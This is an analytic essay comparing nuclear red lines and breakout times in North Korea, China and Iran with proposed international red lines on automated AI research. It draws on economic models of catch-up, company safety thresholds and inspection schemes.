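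The same planner said that the larger consequences would be "far from surgical". North Korea had a million troops near the border, thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul, and missiles that could reach the rest of South Korea. Perry expected the North to retaliate against the South and start a war that could spread. Pentagon planners thought such a war might cause a million military and civilian casualties, according to the Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility*. Nobody could be sure that North Korea would risk its own destruction over one plant, but President Bill Clinton would have put Seoul at risk by ordering a strike.

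Former president Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang that June, and they worked out a tentative deal to suspend reprocessing, according to The Daily Beast's *When We Almost Went to War With North Korea*. Carter announced it on CNN, which made it very awkward for Clinton to order an attack. Under the Agreed Framework that followed in October, North Korea froze its activities at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

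The 1994 line held for eight years, although the United States secured this with rewards instead of enforcement. Preparations for war may have made Kim more willing to bargain, but their effect can't be separated from that of the rewards he was offered at the same time.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. Reagan's first list for Pakistan had left out enrichment, and the freeze had the same gap in practice, because inspectors were watching the plutonium at Yongbyon while North Korea explored enrichment elsewhere. The agreement collapsed, and within three months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

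The spent fuel from 1994 was still at Yongbyon. In *The Crisis Last Time*, Ashton Carter and William Perry warned that North Korea could turn it into plutonium for about five bombs within weeks. Once extracted, the plutonium "could be moved anywhere", and a strike on Yongbyon would no longer remove it. The response window would therefore close once the fuel was reprocessed, well before North Korea had a finished weapon.

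President George W. Bush said that he would not tolerate a nuclear-armed North Korea, but he set no public trigger for an attack. His government was also preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea reprocessed the fuel and tested a device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions between 2006 and 2017, but according to the former American official Christopher Ford, governments did almost nothing to discourage other states from leaving the treaty as North Korea had.

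The red line after 2002 was vaguer than the one in 1994, and part of North Korea's programme was hidden. Neither difference explains much of the United States' restraint, because it had also held back in 1994, when the line was clear and the target was visible. The danger to Seoul was the same both times.

### China before its first test

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons effort in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. By 1963 President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable", according to his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Bundy later dismissed the discussions of preventive action as mere talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials also made plans for it.

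Kennedy never announced a red line to China. In September 1964 an official suggested that a speech might hint at preventive action, but a colleague objected that the warning would help China foil an attack and give it an excuse for building the bomb. Because China had no American threat to test, the case is evidence about whether states enforce private limits rather than about deterrence.

In April 1963 the American military chiefs advised that using overt force against China was "unrealistic", because China might retaliate and might not keep any promise it made under pressure. They thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly backing down. That July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme himself or accept American action.

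Khrushchev was not interested in joining the United States against China's nuclear program. He told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling bitterly, but if a plot against another communist state had leaked, it would have damaged his standing in the communist world. Soviet diplomats also objected to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany some say over the missiles. Kennedy wondered about giving up the plan to win Soviet help on China, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, refused to consider it because allied governments were so deeply involved.

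Taiwan was more willing, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed a commando raid on China's nuclear plants. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. Later that year a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to photograph Baotou with an infrared camera to find out whether its reactor was already "hot" and therefore off limits.

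China made the material for its first bomb at an enrichment plant in Lanzhou, which produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. American analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they mistook a site at Baotou for a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French one. They knew about the Lanzhou plant but thought it was behind schedule. In late August they predicted that China would not test before the end of the year. On 15 October CIA scientists said a test would come within six to eight months, and China tested the next day. The Americans learned that the bomb had used uranium only from its radioactive debris. If Taiwan's commandos had attacked only Baotou, the Lanzhou plant would have kept running.

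This serious intelligence failure did not decide American policy. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, had argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He expected China's leaders to probably stay cautious, because American nuclear weapons could reach China but Chinese ones could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he completed a study of direct action, covering American or Taiwanese air raids, agents inside China, and sabotage teams dropped by parachute.

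He saw real benefits in an attack, chiefly that it would remove India's, and perhaps Japan's, immediate reason to build a bomb. But the Americans might not know all the targets. Destroying the known ones would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible option, but it would have to hit several plants almost simultaneously.

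On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". He approved their advice the same day. They left open the possibility of an attack if war broke out for other reasons. They also left room for one last approach to Moscow, which the Soviet ambassador deflected ten days later. Johnson was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted no war with China, but it is hard to say how much the election influenced the decision.

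The limit therefore failed mainly because enforcing it looked too dangerous without Soviet help. Officials had also come to see a Chinese bomb as less of a threat than Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson think the officials were right, since China did not go on to attack its neighbours under nuclear cover, and that a strike would have done far more harm than good. The case for restraint is less clear when the spread of nuclear weapons is considered. George Rathjens, an arms-control official, complained in late 1964 that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to that spread. India tested a device ten years later, and Pakistan built its bomb largely in response to India's. But India had reasons besides China's bomb, and delaying China by four or five years might only have postponed India's decision.

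### What each state could do in return

China, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not attacked, could each damage something the United States valued. The three states that Israel or the United States bombed had fewer ways to do so, or had lost some of them.

| State | Means of hitting back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | An army already at war with Iran, and no border with Israel | Israel bombed the reactor |
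| Syria, 2007 | Missiles and a large army, but far weaker than Israel | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Missiles, and allied militias that Israel had badly weakened | Israel and the United States bombed the plants |
| China, 1963–64 | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | The United States let the test go ahead |
| Pakistan, 1984–86 | Less help for the Afghan rebels | American aid continued |
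| North Korea, 1994 | Artillery within range of Seoul | The United States negotiated a freeze |

Six cases chosen because they are well documented cannot establish a rule, and other factors influenced each outcome. Still, a state did not need nuclear weapons to deter enforcement. North Korea's artillery was enough before its first nuclear test, which is discouraging for threats between AI rivals that already have nuclear arsenals. Pakistan's best protection against Washington was political, because the United States needed its help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

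The CIA warned in August 1984 that an Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear plants was a "near-term possibility", and that Pakistan would probably respond by attacking India's own, leading to full-scale war. India did not strike. It had to weigh the risk to its nuclear plants, whereas the United States had been weighing the loss of a supply route.

Iran fits the pattern least well because it could retaliate, and in June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. But Israel had spent much of the previous year destroying the forces of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack. Neither the United States nor South Korea had a comparable way to remove the artillery facing Seoul before a strike on Yongbyon.

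## Measuring AI research automation and AI breakout time

Nobody can yet measure how close an AI developer is to recursion (fully autonomous AI research) the way inspectors can measure how close a uranium stock is to weapons grade. AI companies and independent testers publish figures on how much AI research models can do, based on how many tasks the models finish or how fast new models improve. These figures rose quickly during 2026, but no known formula converts any of them into an estimate of how close a developer is to recursion.

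A red line also requires an estimate of breakout time. For AI, these estimates come from theoretical models and expert judgement, and they vary far more than the estimates of Iran's nuclear breakout time did.

### Research tasks that agents finish alone

The most direct figures come from OpenAI, which tracks how its researchers use AI agents, systems that work through a task by writing and running code. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

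Results varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI said in September that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or pause a system, which would mean that it was not running a recursion.

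The 46% does not measure how much of OpenAI's research is automated. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figure can rise because the agents improve or because people learn what to give them. It could also fall if researchers handed over more ambitious tasks. Even an agent that finished every two-to-four-hour task would need someone to decide which tasks were worth doing.

Even an accurate percentage for the research labour done by AI would be a poor guide to research speed. If AI does a share s of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before.

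| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human labour |

This is an upper bound, because agents also take time and experiments need chips. But it shows that research automation differs from enrichment, where most of the work comes early. Most of the acceleration in research would come at the end, when people stop making the last few decisions. A laboratory might take that last step by changing how it works, without any new model.

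### Choosing experiments

Many researchers expected humans to keep making those last decisions the longest. In the summer of 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished thinking up research from carrying it out, and they often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. Some called the missing ability "research taste". Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

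Measuring this ability would give better evidence about recursion than counting finished tasks. One interviewee at a large technology company said that an intelligence explosion would look closer if models improved on benchmarks for judging research ideas, particularly in areas they had not been trained on. A good score would not show that a model could run a laboratory, because a research director also has to decide which questions deserve any chips.

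One of the doctoral students whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that neither humans nor AI can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance. If so, AI might take over choosing research directions without being especially good at it.

### Faster progress and its causes

Another approach is to measure how fast models improve, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, all dating from GPT-3.5 or later, on the same sample of company code, which it had kept out of their training. It published each model's log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI-testing non-profit METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

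Recursion would presumably cause acceleration of this kind, but so would more chips, better data or a new training method. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this objection about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. OpenAI's models had a similar jump in their rate of improvement in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason, and Anthropic may simply have made the same change later.

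The objection is a good one, but agents may still have contributed, and two companies can speed up for different reasons. Outsiders would need internal records to separate the causes. METR has published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026, so some access is possible when a company agrees to it. It is not clear, however, that measurement is catching up with the models. In METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

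### Company thresholds

AI companies have written thresholds for research automation into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as models improve. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework discusses models that become "recursively self improving" and a resulting "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

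That version of the framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a superhuman AI research scientist or from progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. The company said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

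Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems scale up.

These thresholds come closer to defining recursion than any of the published measurements, but they have serious weaknesses as warnings to a rival government. Each company judges its own models, can rewrite the threshold, and promises safeguards rather than accepting a penalty. The speed test also delays the warning. If a company has to see several months of fivefold progress before it declares a recursion, those months count as detection time under the nuclear warning test, and the recursion might be largely over by then.

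### What AI researchers think of a red line

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about red lines for autonomous research, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of these worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

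The interviewees agreed about the risk but were split on whether red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and often said so without being asked.

A forecasting researcher at a non-profit complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. If governments drew the line at 80% on OpenAI's task measure, one company could cross it while people still directed all its research, and another could stay below it by giving its agents harder tasks while automating the decisions that mattered most. An abstract ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would match the danger more closely, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it.

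Uranium enrichment has a milder version of this problem. A 20% limit also falls short of a bomb, but analysts can use physics to calculate how much enrichment work remains, and they can update their estimate of breakout time when a state adds centrifuges. They have no equivalent calculation for a benchmark score.

Other objections concerned timing. One former company researcher said that a red line might block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless when needed if drawn too late. A current company researcher thought that AI might cross a near-term threshold with little consequence. Another expected automation to be gradual, so no single step would look worth a crisis and a red line would be arbitrary in the way Altman warned about. Red lines also had defenders, including an interviewee who called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude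 rule is at least transparent.

The study shows which arguments informed people make, but is much weaker evidence of how common each view is. Field and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and partly from authors who had already written about self-improving AI. They used Claude to help sort the interviewees' positions into categories. They finished the interviews in September 2025, before the measurements described above, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

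The argument for deterring AI recursion by threatening sabotage assumes that each government fears the other's recursion. A government that doesn't expect an intelligence explosion has little reason to threaten an attack to prevent one. A professor at a Chinese university said that people in China mostly doubted an intelligence explosion or thought it was years away, and that Chinese companies were more interested in applications and making money. This was one person's impression from over a year ago.

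### What AI breakout time means

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) brought the term "breakout time" into the debate over AI sabotage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They define breakout time as the time a country needs "to secretly advance beyond permitted levels of AI capabilities", and say that rivals must be able to detect and respond faster than that. More generally, AI breakout time is the time a state would need, after leaving or cheating on a limit, to reach dangerous capabilities or a decisive lead.

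Nuclear breakout time ends at a fixed point, when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, but AI breakout time has several possible end points, which can be years apart. A state might pass the permitted level within days of restarting a training run, overtake its rival some months later, and reach superintelligence later still or never. Two analysts who choose different end points can therefore give very different breakout times for the same country and both be right.

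Breakout time depends as much on where a state starts. Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening breakout time by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. A state that had done this would have to rebuild before it could train anything. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would likewise require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters under supervision during that time. If the state later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it.

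The nuclear treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep its centrifuges. North Korea used this gap, and the draft closes it. A major power seems unlikely to accept such terms, since it would have to give up its AI industry to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. He bases this on construction times. The fastest-built frontier datacenter took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. He wants members to have time to stay ahead if an outsider acquires enough chips to match them and starts building.

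### A model of catching up

The most detailed calculation of an AI breakout so far is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan supposes that two countries agree to pause frontier AI development, and asks how long one has to react if the other secretly resumes. The follower is six months behind the leader when the pause begins.

Gan puts AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would cross the whole scale in 18 months. The second half would take about three months, because better models speed up the research.

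The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stands still and the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the time to catch up is

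T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With a six-month lag, Gan's 12-month catch-up time implies that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.133, since ln(4.9) is 1.59 and 1.59 divided by 0.133 is 12. In the full model, where research speeds up along the way, δ is 10.6% and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's early progress.

The follower needs twice as long as its lag suggests because it has less to copy the closer it gets to the leader. By the end it depends almost entirely on its own research, which is slow in this example.

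### Why the time shrinks while both sides comply

The pause freezes what the models can do, but both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 24 has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the beginning and can do its own research four times as fast, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

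In the simple formula, doubling the follower's own research halves u and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling the research again cuts the time to 5.1 months. Gan's full model gives similar figures.

| Month when the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it | Is the agreement worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
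| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The monitoring column gives the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in expected discoveries per month. Gan derives it from four payoffs, which are the same for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an unanswered breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. A cheat that inspectors catch in time falls back to the value of the race. Cheating stops being attractive when

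monitoring rate × time to catch up ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

A shorter catch-up time therefore requires more monitoring. But restraint gives each country a payoff only 1.5 higher than racing does, and monitoring lowers its payoff by 27 for each unit of the rate, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring needed to keep the other from cheating.

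Gan's window starts when the cheating starts, so detection, decision and response all have to fit inside it. It corresponds to the whole breakout time, as that term is used for Iran. A month's delay in responding brings the last workable date forward from 18.9 to 14.8, and a second month brings it to 10.9.

Gan's pause limits AI capability but lets the number of chips grow, just as Netanyahu's 2012 red line left Iran free to add centrifuges. In Gan's model, a freeze on computing power, like the centrifuge limits in the 2015 agreement, would keep the catch-up time from shrinking.

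### Equal rivals

The example favours the leader because the follower depends on copying. If the follower still starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it is repeating work that the leader did with fewer chips. Since 4.4 months is below the critical window, the two countries could not sustain an agreement for even a day at the assumed monitoring cost. Halving that cost would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible.

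If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so Gan must consider how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't begin.

A red line between the United States and China would probably work less well if China caught up. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and Gan puts it at six. Washington would have less time to respond if that lead shrank or if a Chinese programme relied less on American ideas.

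### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are illustrative, as Gan says. The 12-month catch-up time comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, and the 81% is the value that makes the model consistent with its other assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the first day, while halving it extends the agreement to month 31.8.

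The direction of the result is much more certain than the date. As long as more chips speed up a cheater's research, and chips accumulate during the pause, a cheater that starts later will need less time to cover the same gap. Doubling the assumed length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36 only moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

In the model, the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating still leaves a country that cheats with a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. Countries comply because the 32% chance of being caught makes cheating no better than complying. A government that thinks its survival is at stake would probably want a better chance of catching a cheat. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 10%, even at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either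 country would pay for.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken is itself a disaster. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The shrinking window matters only if a country can gain something from a temporary lead, for instance by using it to attack or coerce the other.

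The response in this model is to restart development, whereas the response in MAIM is sabotage, so the deadlines differ. A leader that means to race has to start before its rival passes it, but a saboteur could in principle act later, until the rival's systems could defend themselves or do serious damage. The threat to restart is also not credible at first. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's risk figures, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather wait than join it. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. A threat of sabotage might avoid this weakness, but it carries a risk of war that Gan does not model.

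### How long a recursion would last

These calculations all depend on how quickly AI improves once it does its own research. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years to reach superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI, whose *Refining MAIM* criticises their proposal, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

Published forecasts don't settle this. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts of the time from automated coding to AI that surpasses the top human experts. The median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. This period begins before research is fully autonomous and ends before superintelligence, so it only partly overlaps with a recursion.

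Part of the disagreement may be about how far away superintelligence is, as well as how much a recursion would speed up progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes a tenfold speedup. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive in a year if it were ten years of ordinary progress away when the recursion began, and in under three weeks if it were six months away. Covering the full ten years in two weeks would take a speedup of about 260 times. Someone who expects a recursion to last days must therefore believe that little progress remains, that the speedup would be very large, or some of each.

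The limited supply of chips is the main reason to doubt an enormous speedup. In 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers raised computing power as a limit, though some saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve. A million AI researchers sharing one company's datacenters would mostly wait for experiments to finish. Choosing better experiments would get more out of the same chips, but probably not 260 times more.

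Present evidence suggests that an AI recursion is more likely to take months than days, but not by a large enough margin for a government to plan on it. A recursion lasting a year would leave enough time for detection and a first formal step, for which Heinonen allowed a few weeks in Iran's case. One lasting two weeks might be over before any board met, and rivals would have to act on the capability alone, as they did with Iran's 60% uranium. For AI, that would mean threatening laboratories where people still directed the research.

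Governments may also disagree about which case they are in, as Israel and the United States did over Iran in 2025. Estimates for an AI recursion differ much more than those for Iran and rest on far less evidence.

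## Comparing how the lines are drawn and watched

A red line on AI recursion resembles an enrichment limit in that a state would have done most of the work before crossing either one. The two are much less alike in how easily others can measure progress, tell civilian work from dangerous work and notice a violation in time. Limits on AI chips and training are more like enrichment limits, but they don't restrict recursion itself.

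Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line itself:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.

The first three overlap with Altman's warnings about incomplete, unverifiable and imprecise lines. The other four concern the threat and how the threatened state weighs it.

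Enrichment limits don't fully meet these conditions either. A percentage is easy to communicate, but inspectors can check it only at plants they know about, and a state with a suitable reactor can use plutonium instead. Abecassis thinks a red line at AI recursion falls short on all three conditions.

### The position of the line

Netanyahu drew his 2012 line at the point where Iran would have done 90% of the enrichment work for a bomb, and enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of that work. The analogy holds here because a developer on the edge of recursion would also have done most of the work. It would have built its datacenters, trained models that can do research and handed them most of the tasks.

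The comparison is weaker for what happens after the line is crossed. Iran would still have needed to build a weapon from its enriched uranium, which American officials thought would take several months to a year. That gave other governments a second, less certain buffer. They would have no such buffer if developers lost control of a recursion, because the danger would come from the recursion itself. Developers who kept control would still have to turn superintelligence into something like a working missile defence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

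Abecassis describes this as a very short "breakout" distance from an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. In his view, a rival that waits until AI systems capable of recursion are at work has waited until the last possible moment. He argues that even if recursion took months, a rival that misread the first signs would have little time to correct the mistake.

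A state could also pursue superintelligence without crossing the line if a few people still directed a very fast project. Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance, so their line would cover what they see as the main route, just as an enrichment limit covers the main route to a bomb for a state without a suitable reactor.

### Units of measurement

When Israel attacked in June 2025, inspectors had physically verified all but 8 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Governments disagreed about how Iran intended to use it, but they could all use the same figure for the amount.

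AI companies don't publish comparable figures. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks but reports how often its agents succeed at them. A government couldn't tell which company was closer to recursion by comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

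A shared unit would help, but an average could still mislead. Suppose AI leads 26% of the work at two companies. At one, it leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, while at the other it leads every task in about a quarter of the projects and none elsewhere. Only the second company has AI leading whole lines of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends reporting automation for each type of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measures. Outsiders would still depend on each company's judgement of whether AI is leading a task.

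Standard tests have a different gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking several research abilities, including generating and selecting ideas, but notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering. A model could do very well on them without being able to decide which experiments are worth running.

Abecassis adds that the speedup AI gives researchers will rise smoothly, so a state could advance in steps too small for anyone to call a violation. States can also exceed an enrichment limit gradually, but inspectors can report the excess in kilograms. The analogy fails on measurement for now, though better reporting could narrow the gap. A California state agency has recommended making companies disclose their automation levels.

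### Civilian uses

A state can make plenty of reactor-grade uranium without arousing much suspicion, but highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and governments have been trying to reduce them. Hiroshima for Peace describes Norway's plans to eliminate its remaining stock and Belgium's efforts to minimise civilian use where that is technically and economically feasible. So other governments had reason to doubt Iran's explanation when it began enriching uranium to 60%. The enrichment level was evidence of Iran's purpose as well as of its breakout time, though it was not proof.

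AI has no comparable level at which civilian demand drops. As Abecassis points out, a developer that trains a better programming model will probably also get a model that is better at AI research, whether or not it wanted one. Customers will pay more for that model. A red line on AI research capability would therefore cover ordinary commercial products, which is the problem the Sanders and Casar bill ran into.

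A red line on recursion partly avoids this problem because it restricts an activity. A bank can use an excellent coding model without letting it design the next one. But AI companies have a commercial reason to automate their own research, because they sell better models. A government accused of seeking dominance could therefore reply, perhaps truthfully, that its companies were developing products. In this respect recursion is more like enrichment to 5%, which is used to make fuel for commercial reactors, than enrichment to 60%.

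### Plants and datacenters

Enrichment needs centrifuges, which have little use except separating isotopes. Once inspectors find a plant and count its centrifuges, they know a good deal about what it can do.

The same chips in a datacenter can be used to serve customers or to run research. In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models and 5% for safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If it moved the customers' share into improving its models, it would nearly double the computing power behind its next model without building a new datacenter. The percentages are illustrative, but companies do divide their chips among these uses.

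Rivals could therefore locate every large datacenter and still misjudge what was happening inside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers errors in both directions. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from two administrations said it had surprised them.

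Nuclear intelligence has failed too, as when American analysts mistook the site at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But they could have settled the question by seeing inside the building. An inspector in a datacenter, by contrast, would see the same racks of chips whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

Technical monitoring could reveal part of a recursion. It is easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden work, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips in datacenters meant only to serve customers.

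A recursion would involve both running finished models and training new ones. The AI researchers would be finished models writing code, much as they do for customers, but they would also have to train experimental models and eventually a successor. Inspectors might detect this training without being able to tell who had ordered it.

The developer's staff would know whether people still chose the experiments. To enforce a ban on certain research, Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and monitoring of where researchers work, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors could use the same interviews to find out who chooses the experiments, which may be a better test for recursion than anything they could measure on a chip. A government would have to let foreigners question its best AI researchers, and those researchers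 would have to answer honestly.

### From the line to the weapon

It takes about 62 separative work units (SWU) to turn uranium enriched to 60% into enough 90% uranium for one bomb, if the operators work quickly and waste some of it. Because the physics is the same for every country, analysts know how much enrichment a given number of centrifuges could do, even if they are unsure how many a state has.

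For AI, the nearest thing to such a law concerns training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their performance on standard benchmarks. They add that performance has improved consistently across fifteen orders of magnitude of computing power. But this relationship does not establish the test score at which a model could run a recursion, or how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

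Developers can't predict specific abilities well either. Abecassis's example is how good the next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Unlike uranium in a sealed cylinder, which stays at the enrichment level inspectors recorded, a model can improve after evaluators have tested it, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work on longer tasks.

The timing analogy fails for enrichment but works better for weaponization. Nobody had a formula for how long Iran would need to build a bomb from its uranium, and the American and Israeli estimates in 2025 differed by months. With AI, the entire time between crossing the red line and having a weapon is that uncertain.

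### Threats that depend on inspection

Inspection would reduce several of these problems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, "so they need not rely on espionage alone". Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state that threatens to sabotage a recursion has to be able to notice one, and for that it needs the inspections that the threat is supposed to win.

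The one way out he sees is to threaten things not clearly connected with dangerous AI. He calls this apparently unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that other governments would have to examine very carefully any access they won this way.

Iran is a partial precedent. Western governments restricted its oil exports and its central bank, which were not part of its enrichment program, and in 2015 Iran accepted much wider inspections in return for relief. But those were economic penalties, and the other governments had something to offer in exchange. Iran was also already under NPT inspection, so negotiators were extending an existing system, whereas AI rivals would have to create one.

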